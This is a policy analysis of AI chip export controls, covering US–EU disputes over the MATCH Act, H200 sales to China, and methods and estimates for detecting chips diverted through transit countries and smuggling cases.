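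Gulf states still have customs posts on many of their shared borders, and moving a chip from Abu Dhabi to Riyadh requires a US re-export licence. The main danger for the union is therefore competition between its members, rather than chips leaking from one to another. If the Emirates offers to match every data centre at home with one in America, Saudi Arabia has reason to offer more, and a small member such as Bahrain has little to offer. The Gulf states could have negotiated jointly, offering one set of security rules in exchange for access open to companies in all six states. But the Emirates would then have had to share an advantage that it had spent years and a lot of money obtaining. An Emirati official told Axios in July 2026 that US partners should apply "similar standards" in controlling such technologies, but he was not talking specifically about the Gulf.

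The Gulf union has had this kind of dispute before. When Bahrain signed a free-trade agreement with the United States in 2004, Saudi Arabia objected that American goods could enter the union duty-free through Bahrain. The agreement went ahead, and Oman later signed one too. A Gulf member that gets a good offer from Washington will therefore probably take it, even if its neighbours object.

### Kazakhstan and Argentina

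A deal with one country can open a route for chips to reach its partners. In November 2025, Kazakhstan announced a plan to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, enough for about 67,000 H100s. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica the following June, along with Argentina and several others, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*. It is in the Eurasian Economic Union with Russia, and goods can cross their border without a customs check.

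The United States still requires a licence for chips going to Kazakhstan, and can attach inspections and location reports to it. Those conditions are the only real barrier to the chips moving on to Russia, since the Eurasian union's own rules do not provide one. An EU exporter selling to a Kazakh data centre faces the same risk. Licensing offices should therefore treat Kazakhstan's membership of the alliance as evidence of its government's intentions, but still check the site and the buyer as they would for any destination next to Russia.

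Membership in Pax Silica does not prove that a country's controls work. Singapore signed both the first declaration and the November one, yet in November the United States also put it on the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) links the tougher attitude in Washington to revelations about chips smuggled to China through Singapore.

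Argentina's position is less risky because its border with Brazil still has customs checks. Mercosur has required its members to negotiate tariff agreements jointly since 2000, but that requirement does not cover export controls, so Argentina could join by itself. Mercosur would also have no rule against the United States later rewarding Argentina with easier licences than Brazil receives.

### H200s for China

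On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the GB300, do not. Chinese officials at first held up imports of the H200 to protect their own chip industry, so sales did not begin immediately.

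The decision put America's partners in an odd position. The EU had listed chips of this class only weeks before, partly to match American controls. Suppose a company in Shenzhen asks the Munich distributor for 1,000 H200s. BAFA can refuse the export even if Washington would allow it, but the buyer can then order from the United States, where the chips must go for testing before export anyway. A German refusal would cost the distributor about $30 million in sales and might not keep any chips out of China.

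A partner can be held to a limit by its own promise or by the supplier state's law. The promises in the Dutch understanding, the 2025 joint statement and the Pax Silica texts are all political commitments that no court will enforce. The supplier state's law, which the United States applies to American chips anywhere in the world, works whether or not the partner thinks the limit is fair, but using it removes much of the reason to ask for the partner's agreement.

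American officials could answer that it is consistent to sell the H200 and restrict ASML's lithography machines. The administration argued that selling the H200 would keep Chinese developers using American technology and leave Huawei with fewer customers, whereas a lithography machine helps Chinese factories replace American chips for many years. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips, but much weaker if the aim is to limit the computing power available to China's armed forces, since 200,000 H200s would add about 3.2 billion TPP at once.

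Partners should therefore judge each item separately. The H200 decision gives the Netherlands no good reason to license its best chipmaking machines for China if it believes they would strengthen the Chinese military. But the United States cannot expect a partner to keep refusing to sell an item that American companies are free to sell. Any new arrangement should include a clause that reopens a limit when the supplier state relaxes it for the same class of goods.

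Draft defence legislation in Congress, published on 8 December 2026, would bar the Commerce Department from licensing sales of the most powerful AI chips to any company in China, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). Whether it would end sales of the H200 depends on the performance threshold in the final text.

### The MATCH Act

The same drafts include the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline for adopting American limits on chipmaking equipment. Senators from both parties introduced it in April 2026. As Stan describes the current text, it would work like this:

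1. Allies have 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment.
2. If they do not, the United States applies its own rules to their companies' machines.
3. Servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories requires a licence. Factories in China that belong to non-Chinese companies are exempt.
4. The rules expire after five years.

The House and Senate drafts contain identical wording on this, so it is likely to survive if the defence bill passes. Stan reported on 9 December that a vote could come that week, so exporters should check whether the president has signed the bill.

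The American case starts from the problem that led to the 2023 deal. If Lam Research has to refuse an order and a Japanese or European competitor fills it, the American company loses the money and China still gets the machine. Reiners notes that the act would put ASML under the same restrictions that its American competitors already face. A ban on new sales leaves Chinese factories with the machines they have already bought, but those machines need spare parts and visits from engineers, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what they can produce. Supporters can also point out that the 2023 understanding took seven months to become Dutch law and left gaps that took another year to close.

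The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic harm (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). China provides about a fifth of ASML's annual revenue, which would be roughly €6.5 billion a year at 2025 sales of about €32.7 billion. Reiners adds that China could retaliate against the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington, and notes that its 2025 limits on rare earths hurt European companies even though they were a response to American measures.

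EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined by video. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of Politico's reporting. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". He also said that the EU's controls were effective and had no leakage. Even if that is true, it does not answer the American argument, which is mostly about machines and services that European companies lawfully sell to China.

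Support from other members was useful to the Netherlands, but it came late. In 2023 the Dutch negotiated alone, and other members had little reason to defend an arrangement they had never seen. By December 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, was saying that Europe "must show solidarity" with a member under economic pressure (Reuters, quoted in Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*).

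The deadline would also favour national action over common action. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026 and the 150 days started then, they would end on 19 May 2027. The final steps of updating the EU's common list took 67 or 68 days in the last two years, so 27 governments would have about 82 days to agree on the wording. The Netherlands could change its own list faster because only one government would have to decide, though it took more than 150 days in 2023. A one-year deadline would let the EU respond through the common list, and Congress would get a control that covered every member instead of one.

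The White House would have some discretion over how strictly to apply the act. Reiners expects this could protect ASML for a while, but the company would still be exposed to a change of policy or president. Discretion also gives the Netherlands a reason to seek a private exemption, which would be another separate deal.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The EU can let its members talk to the United States, but it needs to know about any deal before it is final and make sure the terms do not divide the union.

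| Safeguard | What the member would have to do | What the member gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | Send the Commission and other members a draft before signing | Speed and some secrecy |
| Common mandate | Let the EU negotiate, within limits the members have agreed | Control over the timing and some of the terms |
| Equal treatment on access | Accept better access only if companies in every member can have it | An advantage over its neighbours |
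| Equal treatment on controls | Adopt a control that another member has accepted | Sales, and possibly good relations with China |

Prior notice is the least burdensome option. Since 2017, the EU has required members to show the Commission draft oil and gas agreements with outside governments before signing them. The Commission has five weeks to raise doubts and 12 weeks to give an opinion, which the member must consider but need not follow. For chips, the review of a political understanding that affects licensing or access could be shorter, perhaps 20 working days. In 2023, such a review would have given Germany time to ask what the Dutch deal meant for Zeiss and Trumpf.

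The drawback is that drafts leak. If Chinese buyers had known the Dutch terms in February 2023, they could have ordered more machines before the controls began. The notice should therefore go to a small group of officials, and a member should be able to impose an urgent control first and explain it within a few days.

A common mandate gives the EU more bargaining power, because the EU can offer access to the whole single market and the cooperation of every licensing office. But it also causes delay. Finland would have had to wait for France before joining Pax Silica, and a government that feared losing its chip supply might have been unwilling to wait. Members also have to accept a mandate that includes things they do not want. A Commission spokesman called the Council's mandate for Pax Silica "obviously crucial", according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit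 today’* (2026), but it would have been more useful if members had agreed not to sign separately during the talks.

EU law already supports a standstill on separate deals during joint negotiations. In 2010 the European Court of Justice ruled that Sweden had breached its duty of loyal cooperation by proposing on its own to add a chemical to an international treaty while the members were working on a common approach. A member that signed a chip deal during EU negotiations could face the same argument. It would reply that national security is its own responsibility, and the outcome would depend on whether the deal was mainly about security or access to goods.

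Equal treatment has a precedent in air travel. Several EU members had separate agreements with the United States that reserved flying rights for airlines owned by their own nationals. In 2002 the European Court of Justice held that these clauses broke EU law because they prevented, for example, a Belgian-owned airline established in Germany from using Germany's rights. The EU and the United States signed a single agreement in 2007. By the same reasoning, Germany could not sign a binding chip agreement that served German-owned data centres in Frankfurt and excluded a Polish-owned one next door. The ruling would not stop the United States from treating German-owned and Polish-owned data centres differently in its own regulations, as it did with the tiers of 2025.

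An equal-treatment clause should promise members the same conditions, not the same number of chips. If Germany obtained 30-day licences for operators that passed an inspection, a Polish operator that passed the same inspection should get its licence just as quickly. Germany would then lose its head start in attracting data centres, and the United States might offer less if it had to offer every member the same terms. Large members will therefore resist the clause more than small ones.

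Members will find it hardest to agree on sharing controls. If the Netherlands restricts a machine, other members that make a similar one should restrict theirs within a fixed period, such as six months, or explain why they will not. As with the common list, members would share the outside pressure and any Chinese retaliation. The Netherlands would benefit most, so the others could fairly expect notice before the Dutch government next accepts an American request.

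The Commission could propose prior notice and a standstill as a political agreement among the members, without waiting for the Dual-Use Regulation to change. The equal-treatment clauses should go in the mandate for the planned technology dialogue with the United States. In that dialogue, the Commission should also ask for written confirmation that chip access applies to all 27 members, and for a right to reopen any limit that the United States relaxes for its own companies.

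## Finding chips that were diverted through other countries

Licences and agreements are worth little if nobody notices when a buyer breaks them. Governments and researchers have five main ways of learning about diversion, meaning the movement of chips to a user or place that the licence does not allow:

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two countries' trade records | Goods that left one country and never arrived in the other | Product categories are broad |
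| Watching for sudden growth in a transit country's trade | A new route, within months | The growth may be genuine |
| Inspecting sites after delivery | Missing machines | Inspectors can be deceived |
| Checking company records | A gap between chips sold and chips installed | Companies choose what to publish |
| Following criminal cases | Names, dates and sums | Cases are slow and cover only detected schemes |

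### Comparing trade records

A shipment that crosses a customs border should appear twice in official statistics, as one country's export and another's import. The ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports should therefore be close to 100 per cent.

Suppose EU members record €100 million of server exports to Kazakhstan in one year, up from €40 million the year before. Kazakhstan records only €36 million of server imports from the EU. Two ordinary differences have to come out first:

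- Some goods are still on the road at the end of the year. If delivery takes a month, Kazakhstan's imports should include a twelfth of the earlier year's exports and eleven-twelfths of the later year's, or €95 million.
- Import figures normally include freight and insurance, while export figures do not. If these add 3 per cent, Kazakhstan should have recorded about €98 million.

The adjusted ratio is 37 per cent, and about €62 million worth of servers are missing. That is about 1,650 chips, assuming a price of €300,000 for a server with eight H100s.

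An analyst would then look at earlier years. If the ratio has always been around 37 per cent, the two countries probably classify servers differently. If it was near 100 per cent and then fell sharply, the goods probably went somewhere else.

The method cannot show whether the missing servers contained accelerators, because the six-digit product codes that countries share are too broad to distinguish servers with accelerators from other computers. The EU could give accelerators their own code in its eight-digit system, but Kazakhstan would have to do the same before anyone could compare the figures. The comparison is even weaker between EU members, because their statistics come from company reports, small traders are exempt, and licensing offices generally cannot use a company's statistical return to investigate it.

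### The Eurasian Economic Union after 2022

The best measurements of controlled goods leaking through a customs union come from the Eurasian Economic Union. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU restricted exports to Russia in more than 2,000 product categories. European companies could still sell most of these goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which are in the union with Russia.

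*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) studies exports from the EU and the United Kingdom between January 2017 and December 2023. It simultaneously compares trade before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods with other goods, and the three countries with the rest of the world. An economic boom in Armenia would have raised imports of both sanctioned and other goods, so it could not explain a gap between the two.

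One study found that exports of sanctioned goods to three intermediary countries rose 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months. The three countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia also grew much faster than their exports of other goods to Russia.

In trade records, the ratio of imports to exports was stable at close to 100 per cent from 2017 to 2021. It dropped sharply in 2022 and again in 2023, and more than $2 billion of goods went missing in each of those years. For one category of vehicle parts sent to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, the ratio had been between 89 and 110 per cent but fell to 30 per cent. For some engine parts, it fell from 95 to 17 per cent.

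About half of the unusual exports to the three countries seem never to have arrived. The goods could travel overland through Russia, and no customs post inside the union had to record whether they left Russia. Some trade also went missing on the way to neutral countries just outside the union, but the effect was about ten times smaller. Chupilkin and colleagues think it was smaller because customs officers record goods as they leave the union. The most useful record for any customs union is therefore the one made at its outer border, and shipments that don't have to cross that border on the way out are the hardest to follow.

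Transit restrictions and bank checks both seem to have reduced diversion. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, missing trade in those goods fell relative to other goods, though it did not stop. Sanctioned exports also rose less for products that buyers usually pay for with letters of credit, which require the buyer's and seller's banks to check the customer.

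Extra exports of sanctioned goods through the three countries came to less than 10 per cent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. But in more than 450 product categories they equalled over half of the lost trade, and for portable computers they exceeded it. Diversion from a customs union could therefore be low overall even if most of the restricted chips were still getting through.

The study has several limits:

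- Some goods in the sanctioned categories were legal to sell, because the sanctions covered only part of a category or allowed companies to complete old contracts.
- The comparison of trade records leaves out Austria, France and Malta, whose data had large gaps.
- Official statistics do not capture ordinary smuggling.
- The missing goods probably stayed in Russia, but Russian records cannot confirm it. Russia stopped publishing trade statistics after the sanctions, as the same authors explain in an earlier version, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov's *The Eurasian roundabout* (2023).

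The figures also predate the EU's entry for accelerators and do not count AI chips separately. They are good evidence that a customs union can leak on a large scale, but they do not show how many accelerators were diverted.

### Sudden growth

Growth figures are available sooner than a full comparison but are easier to misread. Kazakhstan exported 2,000 times as many smartphones to Russia in 2022 as the year before, and Armenia 225 times as many cars, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. Such multiples depend on the starting number. If a country sold 50 phones one year, selling 100,000 the next is a 2,000-fold rise. The Armenian figure is stronger evidence of re-export because Armenia does not make cars.

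A report quoted in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* covers only the list of goods that Western governments most want to keep from Russia's arms industry. Kazakhstan's exports of these goods to Russia rose by more than 400 per cent in 2022. Central Asian governments deny helping Russia evade sanctions.

The same kind of growth can look like success. *The Reconfiguration of Intra-Regional Trade in the EAEU under Sanctions against Russia*, by Khmeleva, Kurnikova and Chirkunova, treats such growth as part of the bloc's adaptation to sanctions and puts Armenia's exports in 2024 at 439 per cent of their 2021 level. A jump should therefore prompt a further check, such as whether the country makes the goods it exports or has enough data centres for the chips it imports.

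### Company records and inspections

Published sales figures can mislead too. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, based on where customers were billed. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue, but a reader who saw only the first figure could wrongly infer that the country was buying far more chips than it could use.

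Comparing deliveries with installed machines is more useful. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's own calculation allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

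Inspections can fail even when inspectors are let in. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors say a contractor helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who came to check machines in storage. The real servers had already gone to China, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A count of machines is therefore weak evidence unless inspectors also match serial numbers and see the chips run.

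### Criminal cases

The main public cases differ greatly in size and in how far they have got:

| Case | Sum | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore server fraud | $390 million | Three men charged in February 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Super Micro, New York | About $2.5 billion | Charges in March 2026, one guilty plea in October |
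| Chips sought through Thailand | Millions of dollars | Three people charged |

In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports involving H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The $160 million total includes exports that they only attempted. Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips as having reached China. At $30,000 each, those would be worth about $53 million, a third of that total.

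The Super Micro case is much larger. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, a Californian server maker, which is not a defendant. He pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers in the scheme went there.

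On 8 December, prosecutors in the same New York district announced a new indictment, described in the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The same day, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reported that a federal indictment accused Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, of conspiring to divert servers. No court has yet tested these allegations.

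Singapore's prosecutors charged the three men with fraud. A false statement to a supplier about who will use a server can be a crime under local law even if breaking the American licence rule is not. Prosecutors in an EU member state could bring similar charges when someone lies to a seller to get chips that the common list does not cover.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the same single reason for its licence requirement on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, "an unacceptable risk of diversion". Public cases give some support for this in three of the countries. The fraud case is in Singapore, Megaspeed's data centres were in Malaysia, and the defendants in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* allegedly planned to ship chips through Thailand. Indonesia and Brazil do not appear in any of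 the cases above. BIS may have unpublished intelligence, but without figures for each country, outsiders cannot tell whether the risk is higher in these five than in their neighbours.

### Estimates of chips diverted to China

Researchers have tried to estimate the total from cases like these. The number of H100-equivalents in a set of chips is the number of H100s that would give the same computing power.

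| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, extrapolates from known cases along two routes. Shell companies buy small lots from resellers, and cloud companies that serve as fronts buy large lots and send part of them on. The report repeats the calculation many times with different plausible numbers, so the result is a range. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, but describes those data as patchy and probably unreliable.

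Epoch AI combined two estimates of the total. The first adds an allowance for undetected diversions to the alleged ones, giving a middle estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, giving 700,000. The combined estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 13 times the three-year cap that the 2025 tiers set for Poland.

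Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of diversion that anyone detects. Suppose that chips worth 150,000 H100s from the known cases really reached China:

| Share of diversion detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | About 190,000 |
| 25 per cent | 600,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI treats this whole range of detection rates as plausible. It bases its middle value of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

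Two alleged cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases. The table counts them separately, so the total will fall if the court cases show that some of the same servers appear in both.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on the CNAS method, so an error in the CNAS work could affect all three. Diversion has been large, probably in the hundreds of thousands of chips, but the middle estimate is too uncertain for a government to use in judging whether a new rule has worked. The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese customers use remotely.

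### The claim of "no leakage"

On 30 November 2026 Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, called the bloc's export controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). Xinhua's account makes clear that he was responding to the MATCH Act, so he was probably thinking mainly of chipmaking equipment.

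European controls have not always stopped the goods and knowledge they were supposed to stop, as several cases involving Russia show. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a former employee of ASML and the chip maker NXP to three years in prison for passing information about chip production to Russia. A year earlier, a court in Stuttgart had sentenced a businessman to six years and nine months for supplying electronic components to a Russian maker of military drones. European goods worth billions of dollars also disappeared on the way to Russia's neighbours in 2022 and 2023.

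The claim is more plausible for complete lithography machines. ASML makes few of them, each is very large, and a factory needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain them. A diverted machine would be hard to hide and run. Spare parts and technical knowledge are much easier to move.

Nobody has published the measurements needed to test the claim for accelerators, which the EU has controlled as a class only since November 2025. None of the companies named in Epoch AI's table is European, but this is only mildly reassuring. If there were three separate European schemes and authorities detected one scheme in four, they would have a 42 per cent chance of missing all three (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

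Licensing figures do not help much either, because smugglers do not apply for licences. The European Commission reports that China was the largest destination for EU dual-use exports in 2024, with a quarter of the value under individual and general licences, but that trade was lawful. The 487 refusals that year include only exports that licensing offices stopped.

The Commission could support a narrower claim by publishing how many delivered accelerators European offices had checked, how many were missing, and how many customs officers had seized. Checking a random sample would provide better evidence than making many visits to trusted buyers.

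### Who acts on a finding in the EU

Suppose BIS tells Germany's BAFA that 200 of the 1,000 H100s that the Munich distributor sold to Abu Dhabi have turned up in Shenzhen. The case would pass through several hands:

1. BAFA compares the serial numbers with the licence file. It can suspend or revoke the licence, and it can warn the other members' offices through the secure system they use for refusals.
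2. Customs investigators search for orders, emails and payments. The Dual-Use Regulation requires exporters to keep their records for at least five years.
3. A public prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. If the buyer lied and the distributor had no reason to doubt it, the distributor may have committed no offence.
4. If the servers left from a warehouse in Rotterdam, the prosecutor sends the Dutch authorities a European Investigation Order, a request for evidence. They have 30 days to decide whether to accept it and normally another 90 to carry it out.

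A licensing office can act on suspicion, but a prosecutor needs evidence that a court will accept. If BIS learned about the chips from a secret source, BAFA might refuse the buyer's next order, but the prosecutor could not bring a case.

The regulation provides for information sharing between members on suspicious buyers and routes, and for direct cooperation between licensing offices and investigators. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, can coordinate customs inquiries, and Eurojust helps prosecutors in different countries work together. Neither can bring charges, and Germany opening a case does not oblige Italy to open one.

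Penalties vary even more than licensing decisions. The regulation requires them to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive but leaves the amounts to national law. In early 2025, French law allowed up to five years in prison and a fine of three times the value of the goods for smuggling dual-use items. Italian law set two to six years in prison or a fine of €25,000 to €250,000 for exporting them without a licence. On an order worth $30 million, the largest French fine would be $90 million, while the largest Italian one would be less than 1 per cent of the order's value. An Italian court could choose prison instead, but a company that expected only a fine could treat it as a small cost of doing business.

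The EU has narrowed these differences for sanctions. Under a 2024 directive, members had until May 2025 to make serious breaches a crime. The maximum prison term must be at least five years for trading in listed dual-use items, and the maximum fine for a company must be at least 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €40 million. These minimums would apply to an H100 sent to Russia but not to an unlicensed sale to China, which would breach the Dual-Use Regulation but not sanctions. Extending the minimums to that regulation would remove this inconsistency.

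### The sanctions tool against circumvention

EU sanctions can also target the countries and companies that goods pass through. The mildest step is to list individual companies. On 25 November 2026 the EU restricted trade with 15 Russian entities linked to the military industry, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). The EU has used similar listings against companies in other countries that supplied Russia. But the owners can set up a new company faster than 27 governments can agree to list it.

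Since June 2023, Article 12f of Regulation 833/2014 has let the EU Council ban exports of chosen sanctioned goods to a whole country if there is a high and continuing risk that the goods will end up in Russia. The Council is supposed to use this power only when other measures, including talks with that country, have failed. The Commission first proposed using it in February 2026, for computer-controlled machine tools and radios. The regulation's annex lists any countries and goods currently covered.

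For a customs union, a ban has an advantage over licensing because it binds exporters in every EU member on the same day, so a seller refused in one member state cannot try another. Governments can also use the trade evidence to decide which products to ban, since a collapse in the ratio for one product is a reason to ban that product alone. But a ban also cuts off honest buyers, and all 27 governments have to agree to it.

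Choosing which countries to restrict is also difficult. If the EU banned server exports to Kyrgyzstan alone, a dealer could send them to Kazakhstan and move them on without a customs check. Banning exports to all three of Russia's partners would close that route but penalise Armenia for diversion through Central Asia. Licences tied to verified data centres would be a better first step for accelerators, because a few large sites are easier to check than thousands of shops selling phones.

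The tool covers only goods bound for Russia. The EU has no equivalent for chips that might go to China through Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, and depends on 27 national systems to block those sales.
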